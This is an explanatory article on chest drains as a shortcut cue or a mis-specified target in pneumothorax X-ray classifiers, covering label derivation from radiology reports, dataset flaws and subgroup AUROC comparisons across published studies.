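# Chest drains in pneumothorax detection: spurious cue or wrongly defined target?

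## Pneumothorax, chest drains and what an image classifier learns

A pneumothorax is a collection of air in the pleural space, the narrow gap between a lung and the chest wall. The air lets the lung collapse, partly or wholly. Doctors usually confirm the condition with a chest X-ray. One common treatment is a chest drain (or chest tube), which passes through the chest wall and lets the air out. The drain shows on every chest X-ray taken while it is in place.

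Since the late 2010s researchers have trained image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to find pneumothorax on X-rays. Several do much better when the picture contains a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that one classifier scored 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There are two common interpretations of this gap. One is that the drain is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but the classifier should not rely on it. The other is that the developers chose the wrong target, the quantity to be predicted, because they trained for "pneumothorax present" when the hospital wanted "untreated pneumothorax that needs action".

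### The condition and its treatment

Pressure in the pleural space is normally lower than in the airways, which keeps the lung stretched against the chest wall. In a pneumothorax, air enters the pleural space through a hole in the lung surface or the chest wall, the pressure difference disappears, and the lung shrinks inward. Roberts, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease*, call a pneumothorax spontaneous when neither trauma nor a medical procedure caused it. A spontaneous pneumothorax is primary if the patient has no suspected lung disease and secondary if the patient has an established one. Hallifax, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Pneumothorax management*, put the yearly incidence of spontaneous pneumothorax at 17 to 24 per 100,000 men and 1 to 6 per 100,000 women. Other cases follow injuries, such as a broken rib or a stab wound, or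 procedures, such as a lung biopsy.

On a normal chest X-ray the lungs look dark, with fine pale branches (the blood vessels) spreading toward the ribs. In a pneumothorax, the edge of the collapsed lung appears as a thin white line, the pleural line, with no lung markings beyond it. *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) describes the typical sign as a sharp black region along the lung edge with no vessels in it. This sign can be faint. A small pneumothorax may show only as a sliver of black at the top of the chest, and when a patient lies flat the air moves to the front, where a frontal X-ray shows it poorly. Large air sacs in a diseased lung can look much the same as a pneumothorax. If the X-ray is inconclusive, doctors use ultrasound or computed tomography (CT).

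Most of the danger comes from pressure. In a tension pneumothorax, the damaged tissue acts as a one-way valve that lets air in with each breath but not out. The rising pressure can push the heart and windpipe toward the other side and reduce the flow of blood back to the heart. The patient can die of shock. Doctors who suspect tension in a failing patient may put a needle into the chest without waiting for an X-ray. For some of the most dangerous cases, the archive will therefore hold only X-rays taken after treatment began.

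In less urgent cases, doctors can choose between observation, aspiration and a drain. Under observation (also called conservative management), the doctor leaves the air alone and the body slowly reabsorbs it. In aspiration, the doctor draws the air out through a needle or fine tube, which is then removed. A drain stays in for days, connected to a water seal or a valve that lets air out and keeps it from returning, and some patients go home with a small portable version. A drain is a treatment artifact, a visible or recorded trace of treatment in the data, whereas a patient whose aspiration succeeded may show no sign of treatment on the next X-ray. However, aspiration often fails, and more than half of the patients who have it go on to need a drain, according to *Ambulatory management of primary spontaneous pneumothorax*.

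Many patients with a pneumothorax never get a drain. In a trial by Brown and colleagues, which *Bedside to bench and back again* summarizes, about 85% of the patients assigned to conservative care for a primary spontaneous pneumothorax needed no intervention. That figure may overstate how well observation works, since *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* reports criticism that the trial screened out many candidates and enrolled patients with fairly mild symptoms. Guidance has still moved toward conservative care. Roberts and colleagues no longer treat the size of a pneumothorax as a reason for invasive treatment, and they reserve drains mainly for patients with high-risk characteristics.

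Practice before that guideline was mixed. Hallifax and colleagues surveyed 103 UK clinicians, who chose as follows for a large primary pneumothorax:

| First step | Minimal symptoms | Ongoing symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.5% | 2.9% |
| Aspiration | 41.7% | 41.7% |

With ongoing symptoms, another 35.9% would insert a drain and 19.4% a portable device. For a large secondary pneumothorax with ongoing symptoms, 95.1% would start with a drain. These figures come from an online questionnaire that asked clinicians what they would do.

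Doctors place many chest drains for reasons other than removing air. Roberts and colleagues recommend a small-bore chest tube as the first way to drain infected fluid in established pleural infection. They also recommend offering many patients with a malignant effusion (fluid around the lung caused by cancer) a choice of treatments that includes a long-term catheter, which the patient can drain at home. Surgeons routinely leave drains in place after heart and lung operations. A drain on an X-ray is therefore good evidence that someone has treated the chest, but weaker evidence of which condition they treated.

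Patients with a drain also have repeated X-rays until it comes out. *Clamping of chest drain before removal in spontaneous pneumothorax* lists the usual conditions for removal as a fully expanded lung and no continuing air leak, and the team needs images to check the lung. Veale, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *A national evaluation of intercostal chest drain removal strategies*, reviewed 791 admissions for spontaneous pneumothorax with a drain and found a median stay of five or six days, depending on whether staff clamped the tube before removing it. In the survey by Hallifax and colleagues, 53 of 101 respondents always took another X-ray after removal, and 29 more sometimes did. Roberts and colleagues, by contrast, advise patients under observation to return for a follow-up X-ray after two to four weeks. A patient with a drain can therefore supply several images in a week, compared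 with two in a month for a patient under observation.

The earlier of those images tend to show a tube and air, while the later ones tend to show a tube and a re-expanded lung. Recovery is not certain, though. In *Which clinical factors are predictive of outcome in primary spontaneous pneumothorax management?*, Raza, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) analyzed a trial of portable devices against standard care and found that 63 of 231 patients still had an air leak or an incompletely expanded lung on day four. The pneumothorax came back within 30 days in 13.0% of the admissions that Veale and colleagues reviewed.

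### Training and measuring a classifier

Developers build these classifiers by supervised learning. They collect X-rays and give each one a label, which records the value of the target, here "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". The classifier is usually a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers that turns the pixels of an image into a score between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares each score with the label and adjusts the numbers to bring later scores closer to the labels. For example, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, shrank X-rays to 512 by 512 pixels and trained a common network design with ten passes through the training images. Their labels came from software that extracts findings from the text of radiology reports. Nothing in this procedure directs the network to the pleural line, so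 it can learn to use any pattern of pixels that brings its scores closer to the labels.

Ten invented X-rays are enough to show how researchers measure the result.

| Image | Pneumothorax | Drain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.8 |
| C | yes | yes | 0.7 |
| D | yes | no | 0.3 |
| E | no | yes | 0.6 |
| F | no | no | 0.4 |
| G | no | no | 0.2 |
| H | no | no | 0.2 |
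| I | no | no | 0.1 |
| J | no | no | 0.1 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition, here 4 in 10. Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, and at 0.5 the classifier flags A, B, C and E. Sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag, is 5 of 6, or 83%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that have the condition, is also 3 of 4, or 75%.

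AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and it needs no threshold. The table contains 24 positive-negative pairs. A, B and C each score above all six negatives, which accounts for 18 pairs, and D scores above four negatives, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

Unlike sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, PPV depends on prevalence. If the hospital saw ten times as many patients without a pneumothorax, with the same spread of scores, the other three measures would not change, but there would be ten false alarms for every three true ones, and PPV would drop from 75% to 23%. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on sets in which half the images were positive, a far higher share than most hospital departments would see, so a PPV from a test set with that balance would not apply to a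 ward.

### Shortcuts and groups

In the ten images, the classifier scored every image with a drain above 0.5 and every image without one below 0.5, a flaw that the overall figures don't show. A program that only detected drains would make the same ten decisions and get eight right.

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on an easy cue in place of the features of the disease. The standard teaching example is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on it by recognizing the background, but then fail on a duck in a forest. A chest drain is an easy cue because it is a long, bright, man-made line, often easier to see than a faint pleural edge. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) calls it a typical shortcut in pneumothorax classification.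 Researchers now also use the pairing of drains and pneumothorax as a test bed. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases and 25% of the negatives had a drain, so a model that detected only drains would classify 75% of the images correctly.

Researchers can expose a shortcut by splitting the test set into groups and measuring performance on each. Here, the label and drain status define four groups: pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without one, a drain without pneumothorax, and neither. In the invented example, the classifier is right on all three images in the first group and all five in the last, but wrong on D and E, the only images in the second and third groups. Overall accuracy is 80%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is zero. Measured against all six negatives,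 the AUROC is 1.0 for the pneumothorax images with a drain and 0.67 for D.

Images can be grouped by whether they show a drain only if someone has recorded this, and the original labels often omit it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognized subsets that may affect a model's training, its performance or the clinical outcome. Average performance can then be high because the model does well on a large, easy subset, even if it fails on a smaller one.

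### Three diagnoses

A poor result in one group does not show what went wrong, and accounts of the drain problem often treat different faults as one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a spurious correlate. In the same discussion, they point out that patients with drains are already being treated and so are at much less risk, which concerns whom the system should find. A patient on the fourth day with a drain might have an X-ray that is labelled positive and gets a high score. One could make three separate complaints about this case.

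One possibility is that the cue is spurious. The image shows air and the label is right, but the score came from the tube and would have been as high without the air. The grading instructions in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly define a spurious cue as one that is "not itself evidence of pneumothorax" but tends to occur with the label in a given dataset, so a classifier can use it to score well. Chest drains are the first example they list.

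Or the label may be wrong for the image. The lung has re-expanded and no air is visible around it, but the dataset still records a pneumothorax, perhaps because the report mentioned the one the drain was treating. A classifier that gives this image a high score matches the label even though the image shows no pneumothorax.

The remaining complaint is that the label is correct but the target is wrong for the intended use. The classifier has found air that is plainly visible, but clinicians already know about it, so an alert adds nothing. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system around a narrower target, pneumothorax that the radiologist's report had missed. They excluded every study in which their software detected a chest tube, reasoning that a tube shows clinicians already know of a pneumothorax or some other pleural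 problem. The system flagged 62 of 20,000 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine of them as missed cases.

All of these faults can occur in one dataset, and fixing one may leave the others in place. If radiologists relabeled every image by eye, the false labels would be gone, but a classifier could still base its score on the tube. A perfect detector of visible air, trained on perfect labels, would have neither problem, but it would still alert the ward about patients it was already treating.

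## How a treated patient comes to be labeled positive

Many of the doubtful pneumothorax labels in large chest X-ray datasets belong to treated patients. Most of these datasets use report-derived labels, meaning that a radiologist describes the image in a report and software then extracts the label from the text. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) chose this method for *ChestX-ray8* partly because crowdworkers without medical training, who label many collections of ordinary photographs, cannot label X-rays.

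A hypothetical patient arrives with a collapsed left lung, gets a drain that afternoon and has an X-ray every morning afterward. The last column shows the labels under the rules of ChestX-ray14, the enlarged version of the dataset that Wang and colleagues built.

| Day | Drain | Visible air | Radiologist's conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | Moderate left pneumothorax. | positive |
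| 2 | yes | yes | Left chest tube. Small residual pneumothorax. | positive |
| 3 | yes | yes | No change. | negative |
| 4 | yes | no | Chest tube in place for pneumothorax. Lung now expanded. | positive |
| 5 | yes | no | No residual pneumothorax. | negative |

The label matches the image on days 1, 2 and 5. On day 3 it is negative although air is present, and on day 4 it is positive although the air has gone.

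### From image to text

All five conclusions would be useful to the doctors on the ward. On day 3 they already have the previous report, so two words are enough. On day 4 it helps them to read why the tube is there. The same text causes problems when someone uses it as a description of what the image shows.

Oakden-Rayner (2019) notes in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* that radiologists leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or that they judge irrelevant to the doctor's question. The standard example is a report that reads only "no change compared to previous". Software that extracted every word of such a report correctly would still produce a poor label.

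Radiologists can leave the tube out of their reports for the same reasons, since the ward put it there and knows about it. A developer who later wants to separate drained from undrained patients therefore cannot rely on the reports for that either.

Omissions of this kind produce false negatives, as on day 3, so report-derived labels are not positive for every patient with a drain. Among these patients, the label depends partly on how the radiologist happened to word the report.

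### From text to label

Wang and colleagues built ChestX-ray8 from 108,948 frontal X-rays of 32,717 patients, taken between 1992 and 2015. Two programs search the Findings and Impression sections of each report for disease names. Handwritten grammar rules then discard any disease that the radiologist ruled out or was unsure about. For example, the rules discard all three diseases in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where a simpler search might catch only the first denial. If no disease is left, the image gets the label "Normal".

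These rules account for both errors in the table. On day 3 the text names no disease, so the software labels an image with a tube and visible air "Normal". On day 4 the word "pneumothorax" appears without a denial or a hedge, so the label is positive unless one of the rules happens to cover that phrasing. Reports usually give the reason for the X-ray in a separate Indication section, which the software skips. But if a report has neither Findings nor Impression, the software searches the full text, and a phrase such as "follow-up of pneumothorax" could then cause a third kind of error by producing a positive label on its own.

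Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built a second large dataset, *CheXpert*, from 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Their software searches only the Impression section, the radiologist's closing summary, for phrases that radiologists listed in advance. It labels a mention negative or uncertain if the mention matches a rule for either, and positive otherwise. One positive mention is enough to make the whole study positive. If the Impression does not mention a finding, the software leaves the label blank.

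A blank label does not mean that the report ruled out pneumothorax, but it can easily be treated as a negative. In the training-set counts that Irvin and colleagues give for pneumothorax, 9.23% of studies are positive, 1.42% uncertain and 89.35% negative. These add up to 100%, so the blanks have apparently been counted as negative. The day 3 image would be among them.

CheXpert also has a "Support Devices" label, but it doesn't identify chest drains specifically, since a pacemaker or a central line would also make it positive. The label is positive in 56.4% of the training studies, about six times as many as pneumothorax, so it must often mark devices other than chest drains.

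The third dataset comes from patients seen in the emergency department of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2016. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, describe 377,110 images from 227,827 studies. They ran two labeling programs, CheXpert's and the older NegBio, on the Impression section of each report (83.2% of reports). If a report had no Impression, they used the Findings (12.2%) or the last section (4.6%). The programs both labeled 9,317 studies positive for pneumothorax and disagreed about 1,328. Roughly three-quarters of the studies have no pneumothorax label of any kind, so anyone who trains a classifier on this dataset must decide how to handle them.

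A sample report in Johnson and colleagues' paper resembles the invented patient's. The radiologist notes a catheter in the right pleural space and adds that a "previously seen" hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together) is harder to judge on the new film because the patient was not fully upright. The report is reasonably labeled "uncertain" for pneumothorax, but developers often have to change "uncertain" to yes or no before training. Irvin and colleagues tested both conversions. If a developer chooses yes, this image becomes a positive case with a tube in it, based on air that the radiologist saw on an earlier film.

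Labeling whole studies also loses detail. PhysioNet, which hosts the MIMIC data, describes a study as a collection of images with a single report, so a frontal and a side view share one label even if the air shows on only one of them.

| Dataset | Text searched | Label if the report is silent | Device label | Labeled by radiologists from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8/14 | Findings and Impression | negative | none | boxes around findings on 983 images |
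| CheXpert | Impression | blank | Support Devices | 700 studies, for validation and testing |
| MIMIC-CXR-JPG | Impression, else Findings or last section | blank | Support Devices | none |

All three teams checked their software, mostly against the text of reports. Wang and colleagues used a public collection of hand-annotated reports, only 22 of which described a pneumothorax. They report a precision (PPV) of 0.90 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.82. These figures fit 18 cases found, four missed and two false alarms. Irvin and colleagues had two radiologists annotate 1,000 reports and compared both programs on them using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

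| Task, for pneumothorax | ChestX-ray14 software | CheXpert software |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a mention | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Recognizing a denial | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Recognizing uncertainty | 0.167 | 0.762 |

Johnson and colleagues had one radiologist annotate 687 reports, and found that the software had a precision of 0.945 and a recall of 0.995 for mentions of pneumothorax. Apart from hedged statements, the software therefore identifies these mentions accurately. These figures don't measure whether the reports match the X-rays. A radiologist who annotated the day 4 text without seeing the X-ray might well mark a pneumothorax as present too. Irvin and colleagues did compare report-derived labels with radiologists' readings of the images, but only for five findings, which did not include pneumothorax.

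Oakden-Rayner's later thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), argues that all three datasets rest on the assumption that a report reflects the image well enough to supply useful labels. If the assumption fails, a test set made in the same way will hide the failure, because it contains the same errors as the training set. A classifier that calls the day 4 image positive would then be scored as correct.

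### Many images from few patients

The invented patient had five X-rays in five days, and ChestX-ray14 contains many such series. Oakden-Rayner counted 13,302 patients with more than one X-ray. They make up 43% of all patients and account for 84% of the 112,120 images. The 7% of patients with more than ten X-rays account for 45% of the images. Many of these patients are probably in intensive care and have an X-ray every day, with little change from one image to the next.

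The share of images showing a drain is therefore a poor guide to the share of patients who have one. Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of pneumothorax patients with and without a drain, and takes eight X-rays of each drained patient and two of each of the others. Half the patients have a drain, but 80% of the images show one. Frequent X-rays of drained patients are enough to make drains heavily overrepresented in a dataset, even if doctors use them sparingly.

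Copying text between reports can also multiply errors. If a radiologist copies the phrase "chest tube in place for pneumothorax" into each daily report for a week after the lung has expanded, one patient adds seven doubtful positives to the dataset.

### A radiologist's review of the images

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked the labels of ChestX-ray14 against the images in a review published in *Academic Radiology* in 2020. Oakden-Rayner first browsed around 100 random images from each class to learn what the labels contained. The radiologist then took a separate random sample of 50 images per class and judged whether each label was right, once under a permissive rule that accepted any plausible sign of the finding and once under a stricter rule closer to clinical practice.

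About 80% of the images labeled positive for pneumothorax showed a chest drain. Images with a drain often showed no collapsed lung or other sign of pneumothorax, probably because the treatment had worked. The label's positive predictive value was 90% overall and 60% for images without a drain.

The 60% may rest on very few images. The main text of the article does not give the number of undrained images among the 50. If 80% of them had drains, as in the browsing stage, about ten did not, and six of those had a correct label. A standard 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 31% to 83%. The 80% is better supported, because Oakden-Rayner also checked every pneumothorax image in a ChestX-ray14 test set for the hidden stratification paper and again found a drain in 80% of them.

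However, the two publications apply the 90% to different groups, and they cannot both be right about the same images. The dataset review applies it to all pneumothorax positives. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give 0.90 for the subset with drains and 0.60 for the rest, which works out at 0.84 for the class (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60). If the class figure is 0.90 and the rest are at 0.60, the subset with drains must be at about 0.975.

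A more basic problem with either version is that nearly all the drained images appear to have counted as correctly labeled, although the review reports that they often showed no sign of pneumothorax apart from the tube. If 40 of the 50 images were drained and 10 were undrained, a PPV of 90% means that 45 labels counted as correct. Six of those were for undrained images, so the other 39 must have been for drained ones.

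Oakden-Rayner most likely accepted the pneumothorax label for a drained lung whether or not air was visible. Pneumothorax was the only class with the same PPV under the permissive and stricter rules, which fits this explanation. The PPV for atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), for example, fell from 80% to 50%. A reviewer who treats a tube as sufficient evidence has little reason for doubt when one is present, and so will reach the same verdict under either rule. The 50 images may also have happened to show more air than the 100 from the browsing stage, but the difference would have to be large.

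Counting those labels as correct assumes that a patient with a drain "has" a pneumothorax. Doctors speak this way with some reason, since the lung may collapse again when the tube comes out and the diagnosis stands until the episode is over. Oakden-Rayner accepts that the statement is technically true, but asks what a classifier could learn from such labels other than the look of a chest tube. The PPV of 90% therefore seems to depend on the same meaning of "pneumothorax" that Oakden-Rayner goes on to criticize.

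The PPV depends heavily on what a positive label is taken to mean. Let *v* be the share of drained positives in which air is visible. If a label counts as correct only when the image shows air, the PPV for the whole class is 0.8*v* + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.12 + 0.8*v*. That gives 52% if half of the drained images show air, and 32% if a quarter do. Neither publication reports *v*, so readers can't calculate from them how often an image labeled positive in ChestX-ray14 shows air.

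The review has other limits. One person did all the relabeling, on images with far fewer shades of gray than the originals. Oakden-Rayner also looked only at images that already had the label, so the review can identify false positives but not count cases like day 3, where the label is missing.

### Three faults and their cures

The review's evidence points to three faults in the pneumothorax label, which need different remedies. The first is a false label, and whether a label is false depends on the definition of the target. If the target is visible pneumothorax (air visible on this image), the labels for day 3 and day 4 are both false. The day 4 label is correct under the broader definition, "this patient is being treated for a pneumothorax". The "emphysema" class in ChestX-ray14 is a more clear-cut example of false labels. The word normally refers to a lung disease, but 86% of the images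 that Oakden-Rayner checked showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. The software failed to distinguish the two meanings, and no definition of the disease would make those labels true.

False labels on drained images also do more damage than the same number of random ones. Oakden-Rayner notes that neural networks perform fairly well despite random label errors, but less well when the errors depend on what the image contains. Errors like the one on day 4 all occur on images with a tube and no pleural line, so the tube is the most obvious feature for the network to use.

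Radiologists can fix this fault by relabeling the images by eye if their instructions settle the day 4 case. If the instructions allow a tube to count as evidence, the new labels will repeat the old problem but carry a radiologist's authority. For Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, a panel of board-certified radiologists settled the labels of thousands of test images for four findings, including pneumothorax. A panel makes fewer errors than a single reader, especially when the air is faint, but it cannot identify air that the film does not show.

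A pixel mask marks every pixel that belongs to the air of a pneumothorax, and it is empty if the image shows no pneumothorax. For a 2019 competition, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and the American College of Radiology (SIIM-ACR) released X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 collection with masks drawn by radiologists. Because the annotator has to outline the air, a drained and fully expanded lung should get an empty mask, however the report described it. A network trained on masks also has to learn to locate the air, because if it marks the tube instead, nearly all of its pixels will be wrong. It could still use the tube as a hint that air is nearby, so masks weaken the shortcut without ruling it out.

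Neither kind of relabeling fixes the second fault, a label too coarse for its subsets. Days 1 and 2 are both true positives and would both have a non-empty mask, so the label and the mask don't distinguish the untreated patient from the treated one. The mask's area allows some subdivision because it gives a rough measure of how much air there is, but the mask doesn't record the drain.

The direct remedy is to record the drain as well. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, which means listing a fuller set of subsets in advance and labeling the test images by them. Only the test set needs these labels, so the method takes far less work than relabeling a training set, but it fails if nobody thinks of the subset that matters. Researchers have since added drain annotations to some pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 and in PadChest, another public dataset.

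Without such annotations, clustering can sometimes find the subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax test images by the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes just before its final score. Drains were present in 84% of images in the cluster with few errors and 17% in the cluster with many. The same method found no useful split in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) cautions that training pushes networks to ignore variation that does not help predict the label, so the clusters may not reflect it. By this reasoning, drains should be easier to find because they do help predict the label.

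The second fault remains common. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes*, the standard way to look for systematic failures in medical imaging is still to split the data by recorded attributes, which cannot reveal a subset that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that training methods designed to protect the worst-performing group generally assume the groups are already defined, although the information needed to define them is often incomplete or unavailable. Chest drains are at least visible in the image, so a radiologist with enough time could label them.

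The third fault is that the label is accurate but records the wrong thing, so reading the image more carefully does not fix it. The day 2 label is correct, and a mask would show exactly where the air is, but neither records whether the patient needs something done. Adding a drain label would let developers exclude treated patients, as Graf and colleagues did, but whether to exclude them depends on what the system is for, and more accurate pneumothorax labels cannot settle that.

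Some relabeling projects have changed the question radiologists answer. Google Cloud describes a set of 810 ChestX-ray14 test images for which five radiologists first answered whether the image contained any "potentially actionable clinical finding", then chose among the 14 conditions. The first question is closer to what ward staff need to know than whether a pneumothorax is present, but each radiologist was still judging a single image, which is often not enough. On day 2, the right answer depends on whether the pneumothorax has shrunk since the drain went in or has begun to grow again, so the radiologist needs the X-ray from day 1.

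## How performance differs with and without a drain

In most published tests, classifiers detect a pneumothorax more reliably when the X-ray also shows a drain. The size of the gap depends partly on the classifier and partly on the test's design, including which negatives the researchers chose and how accurate their labels were.

### Tests on public datasets

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the gap when a radiologist reviewed the images misclassified by a public reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then calculated separate AUROCs, which were 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

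The three figures are not quite consistent. If both subsets share the same negatives, the overall AUROC must be the average of the two subset AUROCs, weighted by each subset's number of positives. With drains in 80% of the positives, this gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would require drains in only about 59% of the positives. The team may have used different negatives for different curves, which the paper does not specify, or the 80% may not apply to the images used for the curves.

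Other researchers reproduced the performance gap in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023). They trained a separate network to detect drains, using mentions of tubes in the MIMIC-CXR reports as labels. They then used it to sort the ChestX-ray14 images by whether a drain was present, and got results close to the original ones.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training networks on CheXpert and testing them on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test used 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. In one version all the pneumothorax images showed a drain, and in another none did.

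| Test set | Training images | AUROC with drain | AUROC without drain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.080 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 4,000 | 0.753 | 0.582 | 0.171 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 24,000 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.156 |

Each AUROC is an average over three training samples. Training on six times as much data improved every score, but most of the gap remained.

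Since the negatives did not change, the gap must come from the positives. The networks may have responded to the tube. But doctors may also have drained the larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, and the drained images may have had more accurate labels. Two data science students with no experience with medical images labeled the drains for CheXpert. They discarded images they could not agree on, so conspicuous tubes are probably overrepresented in the drained set.

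### Which negatives?

An AUROC for "pneumothorax with a drain" means little unless we know which images those were compared with. Suppose, for example, that a classifier's scores for negatives are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for positives have the same distribution but a mean of 1. The classifier then adds 1 to the score of every image that shows a drain. The AUROC is Φ(*m*/√2), where *m* is the difference between the mean scores of the two groups being compared and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

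| | Negatives without a drain | Negatives with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with a drain | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Positives without a drain | 0.76 | 0.50 |

If researchers compare drained images only with other drained images, and undrained images only with other undrained ones, they get 0.76 both times. Every drained image receives the same bonus, so the two results match however large the bonus is. Real networks may not add a fixed amount, but a small gap between the two results is still weak evidence that a classifier ignores the drain.

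Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used only undrained negatives, which corresponds to the left column. This design reveals the bonus but leaves out the hardest comparison, undrained pneumothoraces against drained negatives, where the air raises one image's score and the tube raises the other's. Faint air and random label errors pull an AUROC toward 0.5, so a value well below 0.5 in this comparison would mean that the classifier responds more strongly to the tube, or to something that accompanies it, than to the air.

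### What wrong labels can explain

Report-derived labels could produce a gap on their own. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the PPV of the label at 0.60 for undrained images, so perhaps 40% of the undrained "positives" had no pneumothorax. Imagine a perfect detector that scores every real pneumothorax above every negative. The correctly labeled 60% outscore all the negatives. The other 40% look like negatives themselves, so they outscore a random negative only half the time. The AUROC is then

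0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate, but the result is close to the observed 0.77. By the same arithmetic, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on real undrained cases would score 0.77 on this mixture. It would then perform about as well without drains as it appears to with them (0.94).

The calculation assumes that the wrongly labeled images score like a random draw from the negatives. If those images contain something that resembles a pneumothorax, such as a skin fold, they will score higher and the AUROC will exceed 0.80. The calculation also assumes that the negatives contain no missed pneumothoraces and that the 60% holds for the test images. The 60% probably comes from only about ten X-rays. Its confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%, which would give a perfect detector an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.92, so wrong labels could explain all of the shortfall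 or only a small part of it.

Although wrong labels can explain a low score on images without drains, they make the 0.94 on images with drains harder to explain. Oakden-Rayner had found that drained images with a positive label often showed no air. If only half of them showed air, a perfect detector of visible air would score 0.75 on the drained group, assuming again that the rest look like negatives. It could reach 0.94 from the air alone only if at least 88% of them showed air. If the true share is well below 88%, the classifier must have used the tube or something else that distinguishes treated patients.

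### Supine patients in Munich

A hospital dataset from Munich avoids most of these problems because people checked each image for air and for tubes. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested four algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, a maker of X-ray equipment, and three of the algorithms were internal prototypes.

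Two of the prototypes differed mainly in their training data. The team trained "algorithm 1" on ChestX-ray14, with the air outlined in 47% of the positive images. They trained "algorithm 2" on fewer images, some from other hospitals, but with the air outlined in all 3,993 positives. Annotators drew each outline along the edge of the collapsed lung and the chest wall. They recorded tubes only to define the test groups, so neither algorithm learned from tube annotations.

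These are the AUROCs for a pneumothorax on one side, measured against all the negatives:

| | All | With tube | Without tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

Here the overall figures do match the weighted averages of the subsets.

Size does not explain the gap. The air measured less than 1 cm across in 40% of the pneumothoraces with a tube and 41% of those without, and more than 2 cm in 28% and 32% respectively, so the undrained cases were, if anything, slightly larger. Errors in report-derived test labels don't explain it either, though the annotators settled some doubtful cases using the patient's history and earlier images, so a few positives may show no visible air. That would tend to lower the scores of drained patients, whose remaining air may be too faint to see.

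The team also compared undrained pneumothoraces with drained negatives, which algorithm 1 could not tell apart at any pneumothorax size. When drained pneumothoraces were compared with undrained negatives, its best AUROC for any size was 0.856, and algorithm 2 reached 0.974. For pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm, algorithm 2 no longer did significantly better when the positive images showed a tube. The outlines may explain part of algorithm 2's improvement, but the team also added images from new hospitals and dropped the positives whose labels came only from reports, so the experiment can't isolate the outlines' effect.

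CheXNet did no better than algorithm 1 on this kind of test. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran it on 6,258 supine X-rays from the same department. The images overlap with those of Rueckel and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. For undrained pneumothoraces against drained negatives, the results by size were:

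| Width of the air | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 0.593 | 0.542–0.644 |
| 1–2 cm | 0.483 | 0.418–0.548 |
| Over 2 cm | 0.550 | 0.495–0.605 |

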